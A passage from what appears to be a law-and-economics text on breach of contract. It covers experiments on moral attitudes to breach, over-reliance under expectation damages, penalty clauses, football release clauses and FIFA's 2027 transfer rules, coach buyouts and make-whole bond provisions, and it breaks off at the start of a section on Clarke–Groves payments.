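If people saw damages as another way of keeping a promise, they would have no reason to punish someone who paid damages. In *Moral Judgment and Moral Heuristics in Breach of Contract*, Wilkinson-Ryan and Baron (2009) used a series of online questionnaires to test attitudes to breach. Participants were harsher on someone who deliberately broke a contract than on someone who caused an identical loss through carelessness. But participants who set the damages in advance were less punitive than those who set them after a breach. This gives some support to Kraus's suggestion that people can accept payment as an alternative if they agree on it at the start.

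*Breach Is for Suckers* (Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman, 2010) proposes that people often experience a breach as exploitation, which would explain why money equal to the loss may not satisfy them. *Are all contractual obligations created equal?* (Feldman and Teichman, 2010) reports surveys in which people were more reluctant to break a contract they had negotiated than a standard-form one.

Promisors also have scruples about breaking promises, and Wilkinson-Ryan (2014), in *Demand for Breach*, tested how much money it takes to overcome them. She put 90 people at the University of Pennsylvania into pairs. In each pair, the sender started with $6 and could pass $4 to the receiver, who would get triple that amount, $12. The receiver could promise beforehand to send back $6, and 43 pairs made this deal. The receivers learned only after the deal that they could spend $10 on a more profitable task,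 which would leave them $2 to send back.

When the task paid $5 more than keeping the promise, 18.6% of receivers were willing to break it. The share rose to 51.2% at $12 and 72.1% at $24, while 27.9% refused every offer. However, breaking the promise left the sender with $4 instead of $8, and the receiver could not make up the difference. The game therefore measured people's reluctance to break a promise without fully compensating the sender, whereas the theory assumes full compensation.

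A second study came closer. Wilkinson-Ryan asked 200 people to imagine that they had agreed to buy a used car for $10,000 and then saw an almost identical one for less. Some read that backing out would cost them $500 in damages, while others read that the law gave them 24 hours to cancel for free. She adjusted the price of the second car so that both groups would save the same amount overall.

| Saving after any damages | Would break the contract and pay | Would cancel for free |
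|---|---|---|
| $100 | 25% | 29% |
| $500 | 56% | 65% |
| $2,000 | 76% | 82% |

A buyer who cared only about money would have switched every time. Many buyers did not, even when they could compensate the first dealer or the law let them cancel for free. Some may have thought $100 was not worth the trouble of visiting another dealer, but that is a less likely reason for turning down $2,000. The choices were hypothetical, though, and it is easier to act honourably when no real money is at stake.

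The legal rule may affect what people think is right. Depoorter and Tontrup (2012), in *How Law Frames Moral Intuitions*, found that participants were more willing to block an efficient breach when they had a legal right to performance than when the law gave them no particular remedy. This is a problem for the Coasean argument, which assumes that such a right only improves the promisee's bargaining position. However, participants could not renegotiate, so the experiment does not show how many would have refused a good offer.

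In the Bologna experiment, where people could bargain, the reason for cancelling affected the price. Ten tokens would have made the promisee indifferent in every case, but promisees received an average of 12.0 tokens when the other side was trying to avoid a loss and 13.2 when it was trying to get a better deal. Bigoni and colleagues trace part of this difference to a dislike of unequal outcomes, which they measured separately by asking participants to divide money with a stranger. Among those who disliked inequality most, 21.8% accepted offers that left them no better off than if the promise had been kept (ten tokens or less) when their partner was facing a loss, but only 8.1% did so when the partner stood to gain.

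## How does full compensation change the person who receives it?

The buyer of the rare book would lose £20 whatever he did, but the caterer could increase her own loss by ordering the fish early. Shavell (1980) showed in *Damage Measures for Breach of Contract* that her case is typical. Promisees who are sure of full compensation tend to spend too much in reliance on the promise, even when the court measures their losses perfectly.

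### The nightclub's posters

One of Shavell's examples of reliance is a nightclub owner who advertises a singer's appearance. Suppose that spending r pounds on posters adds V(r) = 20√r pounds to the takings if she sings, so £25 of posters brings in £100 and £100 of posters brings in £200. There is a 50% chance that she will cancel, which would make the posters worthless. For simplicity, we ignore her fee and her own costs, and we assume that the posters don't affect whether she cancels.

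If she cancels, expectation damages give the owner the V(r) he would have made, so he collects V(r) either way and his gain is 20√r − r. Another pound spent on posters adds about 10/√r to what he collects, so he keeps spending until this falls to 1, at r = 100.

Damages only move money between the two of them. The posters bring in new money only when she sings, which is half the time, so the combined gain is 10√r − r. Another pound spent now adds only 5/√r on average, so the best amount to spend is £25.

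| Spent on posters | Takings if she sings | Owner's average gain | Singer's average payment | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £9 | £60 | £51 | £30 | £21 |
| £25 | £100 | £75 | £50 | £25 |
| £100 | £200 | £100 | £100 | £0 |
| £144 | £240 | £96 | £120 | −£24 |

The owner gains £25 by spending £100 on posters instead of £25, but this costs the singer £50. If she expects this, she will ask for a higher fee, so he may end up paying for the waste himself. They would both do better if he could commit to spending £25 on posters, but once they have settled the fee, spending £100 is his best choice.

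With this formula, the waste is £100 multiplied by the square of the chance of breach, so it falls quickly as breach becomes less likely. If the singer had only a 10% chance of cancelling, the efficient amount to spend would be £81. The owner would still spend £100, but this would reduce the combined gain only from £81 to £80.

Shavell (2003) gives an example in *Economic Analysis of Contract Law* with a 20% chance of breach. A buyer can raise the value of some goods from 100 to 150 by spending 50 on preparations instead of 5. The extra 45 is a certain cost, while the extra 50 of value arrives only 80% of the time and so is worth 40 on average. With expectation damages, the buyer spends the extra 45 anyway, and the joint value of the contract falls from 39 to 34.

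Refunding the owner's spending instead of paying his lost takings would not help. He would make 20√r − r if the singer appeared and break even if she cancelled, so he would still spend £100. Reliance damages can also give promisees a reason to waste money deliberately. If the $250 machine in Mahoney's example turns out to cost $310 to make, the seller would lose $60 by delivering it, so he would rather breach and refund the $50 the buyer spent on altering his factory. The buyer can prevent this by spending another $11 on something useless, which raises the refund to $61, so the seller delivers.

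### A payment that does not rise with spending

Now suppose the singer must pay £100 if she cancels, however many posters the owner has bought. This is V(25), his loss at the efficient level of spending. His average gain is now 10√r + 50 − r. The £50 doesn't depend on how much he spends, so he does best by spending £25, which leaves him with £75 on average. Spending £100 would leave him with only £50.

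He would buy the same number of posters if the fixed payment were £10 or £500. The advantage of £100 is that it makes the singer face the true cost of cancelling and leaves an owner who has spent £25 with the same amount whether or not she appears. But he is indifferent only at that level of spending. If he had spent £100, he would much rather she sang, because he would take in £200 instead of £100. If he had spent £9, he would rather she cancelled. A tracking payment would keep him indifferent in all these cases, but it would do so by removing his reason to limit his spending.

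Shavell attributes the fixed-payment solution to the economist Robert Cooter. Shavell also notes that a court would need to know a lot to use it, including the value that each level of spending would produce and the odds of every possible production cost. The parties usually know more than a court, so they may be able to write a suitable sum into the contract themselves.

### What courts do instead

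The foreseeability rule and the duty to mitigate discourage some overspending, though courts do not try to calculate how many posters a club should buy.

The foreseeability rule comes from *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A mill stopped when its crankshaft broke, and the owners sent the shaft away as a pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it late, which kept the mill idle for several more days. The court held that the carrier did not have to pay for the profits lost in that time, because a late shaft would not ordinarily keep a mill closed and, in the court's view, nobody had told the carrier that this one would.

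Eric Posner (1997), in *Contract Remedies: Foreseeability, Precaution, Causation and Mitigation*, suggests that a loss courts call unforeseeable is best understood as one considerably larger than average for that kind of breach. If a cancellation usually costs a club £100, an owner who loses £200 may therefore recover only £100. He then has no reason to spend more than £25 on posters.

However, the rule only caps damages at the loss the singer could foresee, and that cap can be too high. If clubs commonly buy £100 of posters, singers can foresee a loss of £200, and the owner is fully covered again. He can also raise the cap by telling the singer before they sign how much he stands to lose. Economists often defend the rule by arguing that it encourages such disclosure, which lets the promisor take more care when more is at stake. Eric Posner finds that argument inconclusive and sees no necessary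 relation between the rule and the right amount of precaution by the promisee.

Courts deduct avoidable losses because the injured party has a duty to mitigate. *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (Edlin and Reichelstein, 1996) cites a 1929 American case in which the Luten Bridge Company kept building a bridge after Rockingham County had cancelled it. The county owed only what the company would have lost by stopping immediately. Similarly, the club owner cannot keep printing posters after the singer cancels and charge her for them. But the duty begins only at the breach, so he can still recover the cost of the posters he put up before she cancelled, even if he put up too many.

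Eisenberg and McDonnell (2002), in *Expectation Damages and the Theory of Overreliance*, doubt that over-reliance matters much in practice. They argue that it cannot occur in most cases, that damages do not fully insure promisees anyway, and that changing the rules would almost certainly cost more than it saved. The first claim is plausible for goods with a ready substitute. If the coal buyer has built a larger furnace and his seller backs out, he can burn someone else's coal, so the furnace is not wasted.

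The second claim is right about the awards courts actually make, but partial insurance still leads to some overspending. If the club owner expects to recover only 60% of his loss, he will spend £64 on posters, which is less than £100 but well above £25. The combined gain is then £16.

### One payment and two people

In *Unity in tort, contract, and property*, Cooter (1985) analysed this as a problem in which both sides can take precautions. The singer can make a cancellation less likely, and the owner can make it less costly by relying on her less. To make the right choices, each of them needs to bear the full cost of a cancellation. That is impossible if damages depend on the owner's actual loss, because the owner does not bear any part of the loss that the singer pays.

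Over-reliance can also distort the singer's choices. Suppose she can cut the chance of cancelling from 50% to 10% by hiring a car for £60. The car is not worth hiring, because the most the two of them can gain is £21 with it and £25 without it. But if the owner has spent £100 on posters, a cancellation will cost the singer £200, and the car saves her £80 on average, so she hires it. That is sensible given all those posters, but their combined gain is £20, when they could have had £25 with fewer posters and no car.

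Eisenberg and McDonnell describe the same effect in a textbook example about a restaurant owner who orders food for a new building. She orders too much because damages will cover her loss if the building is late. The larger order increases the damages her builder would owe for a delay, so he spends too much on preventing one.

The fixed payment of £100 solves both problems. The owner bears the cost of any extra posters, and the singer saves only £40 by hiring the car, so she doesn't hire it.

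### Bargaining after the money is spent

If a contract would send the rare book to the wrong person, the parties can sometimes negotiate a better result, but they cannot recover money already spent on posters. Rogerson (1984), in *Efficient Reliance and Damage Measures for Breach of Contract*, assumed that the two sides could always reach a deal after a breach and still found that three standard remedies lead to too much investment. Of the three, an order to perform the contract does best, and reliance damages do no better than expectation damages.

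Rogerson found that people invest too little without an enforceable contract, which economists call the holdup problem. Another example from Shavell shows why. A buyer can spend 15 to raise the value of some goods from 100 to 120, but the seller can walk away whenever production costs more than the agreed price. When that happens, the buyer has to offer more money, and the seller captures half of the extra 20. The improvement is worth 16 on average to the pair but only 11 to the buyer, so he doesn't spend the 15.

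Edlin and Reichelstein found a way to make these two errors offset each other. Suppose a manufacturer can invest in a machine that lowers her costs by £1 per unit. Her customer is equally likely to need 40 units or 160, so the machine will save £100 on average. They sign a contract for 80 units, and courts award expectation damages.

If the customer needs only 40, he pays damages on the other 40. Those damages equal the price minus the manufacturer's costs, so the machine raises them by £1 per unit. She gains £80 from the machine, although it saves only £40 in production costs. If he needs 160, the machine saves £160, but they have to bargain over the extra 80 units. If the customer captures half the saving on those units, she gains £120. Her average gain is therefore £100, the same as the average saving, so she has the right incentive to invest.

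The parties need a quantity they can adjust, which a club booking one singer for one night does not have. They also need to estimate the odds fairly well. If both sides invest, the method generally fails under expectation damages, because the party who breaks the contract is not overpaid in the same way. Edlin and Reichelstein show that orders to perform can work for both sides, but only if the parties' costs, valuations and way of sharing the gains from bargaining meet certain conditions.

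### A laboratory test

Sloof, Oosterbeek and colleagues (2001), in *Breach remedies, reliance and renegotiation*, tested these predictions on 200 students at the University of Amsterdam. In each of 12 rounds, the computer anonymously paired a buyer with a seller, and each student played each role for six rounds. The buyer chose an investment between 0 and 100. Each unit made the good worth 100 points more to the buyer, but the total cost was the square of the investment, so each extra unit cost more than the last.

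A wheel of fortune then determined whether the seller received an outside offer of 7,000 points, which was usually more than the good was worth to the buyer. Every player faced a 20% chance of this offer in half the rounds and a 60% chance in the other half. The efficient investment was 40 when the chance was 20%, and 20 when it was 60%. If the rule allowed it, the seller could then break the contract and pay damages, and the pair had up to four rounds of bargaining to agree on something better.

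| Rule | Predicted investment, 20% chance | Actual | Predicted investment, 60% chance | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 20 | 28.8 | 10 | 21.9 |
| Fixed payment | 40 | 46.7 | 20 | 32.2 |
| Order to perform | 45 | 49.9 | 35 | 46.6 |
| Expectation damages | 50 | 52.5 | 50 | 49.3 |
| Reliance damages | 50 | 58.1 | 85 or 90 | 68.9 |

The best evidence for Shavell's theory is how buyers responded to the chance of an outside offer. When the offer became three times as likely, buyers with a fixed payment cut their average investment from 46.7 to 32.2. Buyers with expectation damages barely changed theirs, although their investment was now three times as likely to be wasted. The difference grew with experience. In the last rounds with a 60% chance of an outside offer, investment averaged 25.8 under the fixed payment and 50.3 under expectation damages.

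The fixed payment was 3,400 points. At the efficient investment, a breach would have cost the buyer 4,400 points when the chance was 20% and 2,400 when it was 60%, so the payment did not match the loss in either case. The payment still restrained spending because buyers could not raise it by investing more.

Under reliance damages, buyers invested the most, as predicted, and invested more when the outside offer became more likely. Like Mahoney's buyer, they could gain by making a breach too expensive for the seller. They used this strategy less than the theory predicted, and Sloof and colleagues suggest that sellers were prepared to punish excessive investment during bargaining.

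Better investment did not always leave the pairs with more money. When the chance of an outside offer was 20%, pairs with a fixed payment earned 73% of the most they could have earned together, compared with 87% under expectation damages and 94% under an order to perform. Most of the fixed payment's shortfall came from bargaining. Sellers sometimes broke the contract when the good was worth more to the buyer, and the pairs then lost points by delaying a deal or failing to reach one. When the chance was 60%, pairs earned 81% with a fixed payment and 76% under expectation damages, but the difference was not statistically significant.

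Sloof, Leuven and colleagues (2003) removed the bargaining stage in a companion experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Reliance Levels under Alternative Breach Remedies*. Buyers did not overinvest with a fixed payment, but those with expectation damages again invested as if they were fully insured. Pairs who could not bargain earned more under all three kinds of payment than pairs who could. They also invested closer to the efficient amounts, and the sellers made few costly mistakes about when to break the contract.

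## Does agreeing the price in advance end the dispute?

The researchers chose the fixed payment in the Amsterdam experiments, but in an ordinary contract the parties have to choose it themselves. Lawyers call this agreed payment liquidated damages. If the caterer and the couple write a £4,000 cancellation payment into their contract, she doesn't have to prove her costs after a cancellation, and the couple know what cancelling will cost them. The two sides may still argue about whether the clause applies and whether a court should enforce it, and £4,000 may no longer match her loss by the day of the wedding.

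### When an agreed sum is a penalty

If the contract said £9,000 instead, a court might refuse to enforce it, because common-law courts have long rejected sums they regard as penalties. The modern English rule came from a 1914 House of Lords case in which the tyre maker Dunlop charged a dealer £5 for each tyre sold below list price. The judges asked whether the sum was a genuine attempt to estimate the loss in advance or a threat to deter a breach, and they upheld the charge.

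A century later, the UK Supreme Court replaced that test in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015). The law firm HSF Kramer explains in *Supreme Court rewrites English law rule on penalties* (2015) that courts can now enforce an agreed sum even if it deters breach and bears no relation to the loss. The sum is a penalty only if it is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the contract kept.

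The court decided two appeals together. In one, Barry Beavis had overstayed the two free hours at a retail park by almost an hour, and ParkingEye, the company running the car park, charged him £85. His overstay cost ParkingEye nothing. According to Mondaq's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi*, the judges upheld the charge because it kept spaces free for shoppers and paid for running the scheme. In the other, Talal El Makdessi had sold a large stake in his advertising group and broken his promise not to compete with it. Under the contract, this meant he lost the remaining instalments of the price, worth up to about $44 million, and the buyer could buy his other shares at a price that excluded goodwill. The judges enforced both terms because the buyer had paid heavily for goodwill that depended on his loyalty.

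Neither sum was an indifference payment. ParkingEye made its money from drivers who overstayed, so it was better off when they broke the rules. A company in that position has a reason to make its signs hard to read, although the signs at this car park were large and plentiful.

The court was especially reluctant to interfere with commercial deals. Clifford Chance's *Landmark Supreme Court decision* (2015) quotes the majority's presumption that well-advised parties of similar bargaining power "are the best judges of what is legitimate". Mondaq's *Supreme Court unshackles the rule on penalties* reports that the judges also refused to extend the rule beyond clauses that take effect on a breach. Careful drafting may therefore avoid the rule. A term that charges a business customer £9,000 for breaking a contract might be a penalty, but the rule might not apply if the term instead gives the customer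 a right to leave for £9,000. Courts look at the substance of a clause as well as its wording, so the parties can still argue about which kind they signed.

### Paying for a promise that only you value

American courts traditionally ask whether the agreed sum was a reasonable forecast of the loss. Goetz and Scott (1977), in *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle*, objected that these courts strike down deterrent sums even when both sides agreed to them freely and fairly. They argued that people who expect to suffer losses they cannot prove have good reason to settle the amount in advance, and that the promisor may be the cheapest insurer against those losses.

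Forsyth's swimming pool shows the appeal of agreeing damages in advance. Suppose a shallow pool would cost him £8,000 in lost enjoyment, but he expects a court to award only £2,500. The builder thinks there is a 5% chance of making the pool too shallow. Setting damages at £8,000 in the contract would cost the builder another £275 on average, so he could add that to the price and be no worse off. Forsyth would then be fully compensated for a shallow pool without having to prove his loss to a judge.

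He would also have little reason to exaggerate. Asking for £20,000 would add another £600 to the price, for extra cover worth £600 to him on average. He has to pay for his stated valuation before anyone knows whether the builder will make a mistake, so he can't easily gain by inflating it afterwards.

But £20,000 would give him the same motive as the overpaid caterer, so he might not point out that the diggers have stopped too soon. Courts therefore have reason to be wary of very large sums, particularly when the person who would collect can influence whether the contract is broken. The other weakness in the argument is that many people don't read such clauses or don't expect to break the contract, so the price may not adjust as neatly as it does here.

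### Making a newcomer pay

An agreed sum can harm a third party even when both parties to the contract understand and want it. In 1987 the economists Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed that a buyer and a supplier can use damages to take money from a rival supplier that has not yet entered the market.

In a model from lecture notes at AUEB, a university in Athens, a buyer values a machine at £100 and the existing supplier can make it for £50 (the notes' figures are multiplied by 100 here). A newcomer may enter the market, with a cost equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100. With no contract, a newcomer with a cost below £50 wins the sale by charging just under £50. Otherwise the existing supplier charges £100.

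Suppose the buyer and the existing supplier sign a contract at £75, with damages of £50 if the buyer goes elsewhere. The buyer will switch only if the newcomer charges £25 or less, because £25 plus the £50 in damages equals the contract price. Expectation damages would be £25, the supplier's lost profit.

| Arrangement | Buyer's average gain | Supplier's average gain | Newcomer's average gain | Total |
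|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | £25 | £25 | £12.50 | £62.50 |
| £75 price, £25 damages | £25 | £25 | £12.50 | £62.50 |
| £75 price, £50 damages | £25 | £31.25 | £3.13 | £59.38 |

With damages of £25, the supplier is indifferent to losing the sale, and the newcomer gets it whenever he can make the machine for less than the supplier can. Doubling the damages to £50 forces a newcomer with a cost below £25 to hand over more of his profit. It also keeps out newcomers with costs between £25 and £50, even though they could make the machine for less than the supplier. The buyer is no worse off, so neither party to the contract has reason to object.

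The supplier may struggle to stick to this plan. If a newcomer with a cost of £40 appears, the supplier could lower the damages to £30 and let the newcomer sell at £45. The supplier would then make £30 instead of £25, the newcomer would make £5, and the buyer would still gain £25. Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, found that Aghion and Bolton's result disappears when this kind of renegotiation is possible. But the result returns when the supplier can invest in the relationship, provided the newcomer has some market power and the courts cannot verify the supplier's costs.

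### The footballer's fixed price

Football clubs in Spain use a similar arrangement. Since 1985 Spanish law has let a professional player leave before his contract ends if he pays compensation, which the contract can fix in advance. His new club usually provides the money. The player and his current club therefore agree on a sum that both expect an outsider to pay, and a player who accepts a higher sum can ask for better wages in return.

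In August 2017 Paris Saint-Germain funded the €222 million needed to release the Brazilian forward Neymar from his contract with Barcelona. The previous record transfer fee was about €105 million, so Barcelona had presumably thought the sum would keep buyers away. Spain's league refused to accept the payment, citing concerns about the French club's finances, but Neymar's lawyers paid Barcelona directly and he left the same day.

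The clause had fixed the price of leaving but not what else the two sides owed each other, and they then spent years arguing about a bonus connected with the contract Neymar had signed the year before he left. Barcelona withheld the unpaid part and demanded some of the rest back. Neymar sued for what he said he was owed. In 2020 a Spanish court ordered him to pay the club €6.7 million, and they settled their remaining disputes in 2021.

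The €222 million also did not settle how much Barcelona had lost. Other clubs knew that it had money and needed a replacement. It soon agreed to pay initial fees of about €105 million for Ousmane Dembélé and €120 million for Philippe Coutinho, which used up the whole sum. In response to the episode, Barcelona set Lionel Messi's next release clause at €700 million, and Real Madrid set Karim Benzema's at €1 billion. Nobody seriously thought these players would cost that much to replace. The clauses were meant to keep them from leaving, and the older penalty rule was designed to stop agreed damages from being used that way.

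A fixed sum can also become too low. Erling Haaland joined the German club Borussia Dortmund as a teenager, with a release clause that made the club more attractive to him. He scored 86 goals in 89 matches, and Manchester City bought him in 2022 by meeting the clause, at about €60 million. Common estimates of his market value were more than twice that.

Outside Spain, a release clause may not even settle whether the player can leave. In 2013 Arsenal offered Liverpool £40,000,001 for Luis Suárez, believing that any bid over £40 million would release him. Liverpool refused to sell. Its owner, John Henry, later said that the clause existed but the club had decided to keep him anyway. Suárez signed a new contract and left for Barcelona the following summer for a much higher fee.

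### A coach's remaining salary

American universities often promise a dismissed football coach most of the salary left on his contract. This avoids estimating what he is worth, and the sum falls each month as the contract runs down. But the university usually owes nothing if it dismisses him for "cause", meaning serious misconduct or another breach that the contract lists. The coach may also have to look for work and let the university deduct his new pay from what it owes him.

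Louisiana State University (LSU) hired Brian Kelly in 2021 on a ten-year contract worth about $95 million. It dismissed him in October 2025, the day after a heavy defeat by Texas A&M. If the dismissal was without cause, LSU owed him 90% of his remaining pay, about $54 million, in instalments until 2031. According to his lawsuit, LSU offered to settle for a lump sum of $25 million and then $30 million, and he refused both offers.

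LSU's lawyers then suggested that the university had not formally dismissed Kelly, because the athletic director who gave him the news lacked the authority to fire him, and that it might have cause after all. Kelly asked a Louisiana court to declare that LSU had dismissed him without cause. In late November LSU confirmed in writing that it had, and accepted that it owed him the full sum, subject to his duty to look for another job.

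The formula for Kelly's pay was never in doubt, but the two sides disputed whether he was owed $54 million or nothing. With that much money at stake, even a weak argument that LSU had cause to fire him was worth trying. If LSU had thought it had a 10% chance of winning in court, that chance would have been worth $5.4 million, far more than its likely legal fees.

The deduction for new earnings creates a different problem. Suppose a university owes a dismissed coach $8 million a year and another team offers him a job. Any salary up to $8 million reduces what his old university pays by the same amount, so he gains no money by working. He and the new team have no reason to agree on a high salary, because only the old university benefits from it. They would both do better if the team paid him little now and promised him generous pay after the buyout ends. Like Aghion and Bolton's buyer and supplier,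 they can write a contract that benefits them both at a third party's expense.

Arkansas ran into this after dismissing Bret Bielema in 2017. He took a junior, modestly paid job with a professional team, the New England Patriots. The foundation responsible for his buyout stopped paying and accused him of not trying hard enough to find better work. He sued, the foundation countersued, and they settled. Bielema could reasonably say that working under one of the most successful coaches in the sport was good for his career. An outsider would find it very hard to tell whether he took the job for that reason or to preserve the buyout.

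A contract can avoid these arguments by dropping the deduction, but the payment then no longer matches the loss. Texas A&M gave Jimbo Fisher a longer guaranteed contract in 2021, after his best season there. Two years later it dismissed him and owed him more than $75 million, with no deduction for any salary he earned elsewhere. His value to the university had fallen sharply, but the price of dismissing him had been set in 2021, when the university was optimistic about him.

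### Diarra and football's default price

Most footballers' contracts outside Spain have had no agreed exit price, so tribunals have had to set the compensation when a player or club breaks one. FIFA, the sport's world governing body, told them in Article 17 of its transfer regulations to consider factors including the player's pay, the time left on his contract and the "specificity of sport".

Two cases from the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which hears appeals against FIFA decisions, show how little this settled. In 2008 the court awarded the Scottish club Hearts £150,000 for the departure of Andy Webster, based on the salary left on his contract. The next year it awarded Ukraine's Shakhtar Donetsk almost €11.9 million for the departure of Matuzalem, based largely on the value of his services. The awards differed partly because the players were not equally valuable and partly because the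 court measured the loss differently.

Lassana Diarra, a French midfielder, challenged these rules after falling out with Lokomotiv Moscow over a steep pay cut in 2014. The club held him responsible for ending the contract and claimed €20 million, later reduced to €10.5 million, according to CR Hoy's *FIFA anuncia nuevo sistema de traspasos a partir de 2027* (2026). FIFA's rules could make a player's next club share his debt, so the Belgian club Charleroi, fearing it would have to pay, dropped its plan to sign him.

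In October 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that parts of FIFA's system broke EU law on free movement and competition. According to the law firm Withers' *The new FIFA regulations on the status and transfer of players* (2026), the court objected to the rules on compensation and on the new club's liability, to sanctions against the new club, and to the old national association's power to block the player's registration. The court did not give players a right to break their contracts without paying compensation. Diarra had claimed €65 million from FIFA and the Belgian association, but in June 2026 he settled with FIFA, which admitted no liability and paid no damages, according to Nieuws.nl's *FIFA schikt met Lassana Diarra over transferregels* (2026).

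Temporary rules followed in December 2024 and remain in place until the end of 2026. LCA's *The New FIFA RSTP* (2026) describes their standard as "positive interest" (another name for the expectation measure) together with the value left on the contract. In *Bureau of the Council approves new regulatory framework* (2026), FIFA announced a permanent replacement, agreed with clubs, leagues and the players' union, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

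The new Article 17 lets clubs and players fix compensation in advance, with a different sum for each side if they wish. FIFA's tribunal may reduce the sum, "with restraint", if it is excessively high, and must ignore it if it is manifestly unfair. FIFA has in effect written its own penalty rule, with the same vague boundary. The Spanish sports site El Desmarque presented this as the end of abusive clauses in *No más culebrones como el de Julián Álvarez* (2026), after a long saga over the Atlético Madrid forward. That may be optimistic, because the regulations give no figure above which a clause is excessive. The rule on agreed sums also covers only contracts signed from 1 January, as the sports lawyer Nir Inbar points out in *FIFA’s 2027 RSTP Reform* (2026).

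The new text permits release clauses but does not require them, although some reports, including one by the football site Goal, said that every contract would need a release figure. The regulatory specialist Darren Bailey, quoted in City AM's *Has Fifa quietly made mandatory release clauses the future of football transfers?* (2026), expects practice to vary with the player, the club and local law.

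Without an agreed sum, the injured side can claim its full loss, and it must receive at least the salary left on the contract except in extraordinary circumstances. That salary is a natural starting point when a club dismisses a player, but when a player leaves, Inbar observes, it is money the club no longer has to pay. Suppose a player has two years left at €3 million a year and his services are worth €5 million a year. When he leaves, the club loses €10 million of services and saves €6 million in wages, so its loss is €4 million, but the minimum award is €6 million. If his form has collapsed and his services are worth only €2 million a year, the club is €2 million better off without him and can still claim €6 million.

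A club in that position has a strong reason to make the player leave in a way that counts as his breach. Clubs have pressured unwanted players before, for example by making them train alone. The new rules prohibit this and allow a penalty of up to six months' salary for abusive conduct. In this example, the maximum penalty is €1.5 million, much less than the €6 million the club could collect, though a tribunal that recognised the plan would probably treat the club as the one in breach.

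The minimum can overpay players too. If a club wrongly dismisses someone with €6 million left on his contract and he finds a job worth €4 million, his loss is €2 million. Kaufman & Canoles' *FIFA's 2027 Transfer System Overhaul* (2026) explains that the minimum award overrides the new duty to limit losses, so he can keep the €4 million and still receive €6 million. FIFPRO (2026), the global players' union, welcomes this as fair to players whose clubs have mistreated them. The minimum should deter clubs from breaking contracts, and it avoids arguments like those between Arkansas and Bielema. But it leaves the player €4 million better off than if the club had honoured the contract.

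The new rules also give clubs a reason to wait. FIFA will presume that a club encouraged a breach if it signs the player within 45 days, so a club can wait until day 46, when the old club will have to prove the encouragement. Repeat offences bring heavier sanctions only within a two-year period, and Withers expects that clubs could wait for that to expire too. For a first offence, a club that breaks a contract in its early, specially protected years normally faces a warning and a fine with no stated minimum, which a rich club could treat as a business expense.

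### A price that moves with interest rates

Company bonds deal more precisely with the problem of an agreed sum becoming outdated. A company that borrows at 6% will want to repay early and borrow again if interest rates fall, but the bondholders would then have to reinvest at the lower rate. Many bonds therefore have a make-whole provision, which lets the company repay at any time by giving the holder the larger of the bond's face value and the present value of the remaining payments.

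Take a $1,000 bond that pays $60 a year and has three years left. The contract sets the discount rate at the yield on US government bonds of similar length plus half a percentage point. If that yield is 3.5%, the discount rate is 4%, and the three remaining payments are worth

$60/1.04 + $60/1.04² + $1,060/1.04³ = $57.69 + $55.47 + $942.34 = $1,055.50.

If the holder reinvests $1,055.50 at 4%, she can reproduce every payment she would have received. An older type of clause might have let the company repay at a fixed price of $1,030, which would leave her $25.50 short.

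| Discount rate | Value of remaining payments | Company pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,115.36 | $1,115.36 |
| 4% | $1,055.50 | $1,055.50 |
| 6% | $1,000.00 | $1,000.00 |
| 8% | $948.46 | $1,000.00 |

The formula adjusts for government interest rates but not for the company's credit. Suppose investors want 1.5 percentage points more than the government yield for lending to this company. They would discount the payments at 5%, so the bond would sell for $1,027.23, and a holder who received $1,055.50 would gain $28.27. If the company were in serious trouble and its bonds were selling for $700, the holder would gain $355.50.

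Holders in that position have a reason to look for anything that would trigger the payment. In 2016 a federal judge in New York ruled that bondholders of Cash America, a pawnshop chain, could claim a make-whole payment because the company had broken the bond's terms by spinning off its online lending business, even though it had not chosen to repay early. Some borrowers then started adding terms that ruled out a make-whole payment after a default.

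Borrowers have tried to avoid paying prices they agreed to in advance. In 2013 Energy Future Holdings, a Texas power company, disclosed a proposal for one of its subsidiaries to enter bankruptcy and refinance its bonds without the make-whole payment for early repayment. The bankruptcy made the debt due immediately, and the subsidiary argued that paying a debt already due could not count as paying early. More than $400 million was at stake. A federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the argument in 2016, but one in New York accepted a similar argument from another company the following year. The bonds were worded slightly differently, and neither case depended on how the payment was calculated.

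Footballers' contracts could also use a formula. Withers' *The Diarra ruling* (2026) suggests that a flexible, dynamic release clause might strike a better balance between clubs and players. Haaland's price, for example, could have risen with his goals. But the club would have had some influence over that price, because a club decides how often a striker plays. Bond formulas can largely avoid this problem by using government yields, which neither the company nor the holder can do much to change.

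Agreeing a price in advance did not prevent a dispute over Antoine Griezmann, whom Atlético Madrid had on loan from Barcelona in 2022. Atlético would reportedly have to buy him for €40 million if he played at least 45 minutes in half of the matches for which he was available. In the first weeks of the season, he repeatedly came on as a substitute after about an hour. Barcelona considered legal action. In October the clubs agreed on a fee of around €20 million, and Griezmann was soon starting matches again.

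## How do Clarke–Groves payments work, and why are they rarely used?

When someone breaks a contract, a court can start from what was promised, but many joint decisions involve no promise. If a council builds a car park, some residents gain and others lose, and nobody had promised the losers that the land would stay empty. The council still needs to know whether the gains exceed the losses. If it asks residents, supporters will overstate their gains and opponents their losses, for the same reason that Erika might overstate what her piano is worth to her.

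Clarke–Groves payments remove the reason to exaggerate by charging each person for the effect of their report on everyone else. Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) applied the idea to auctions and to a state agency that would buy and sell a commodity. Clarke's *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971) applied it to goods that a whole community shares, and Groves's *Incentives in Teams* (1973) to companies whose divisional managers report to a head office. Clarke and Groves knew nothing of each other's work or of Vickrey's, according to Tideman and Tullock's *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (1976). Economists often call the general method VCG, after Vickrey, Clarke and Groves.

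### A car park and three neighbours

Suppose the car park is worth £60 to A, who owns a shop nearby, but −£20 to B and −£30 to C because of noise and lost views. (These figures include each person's share of the building costs.) The total is £10, so the council should build it. Each neighbour reports a value, and the council builds if the reported values add up to more than zero. It then works out how each report affected the other two people.

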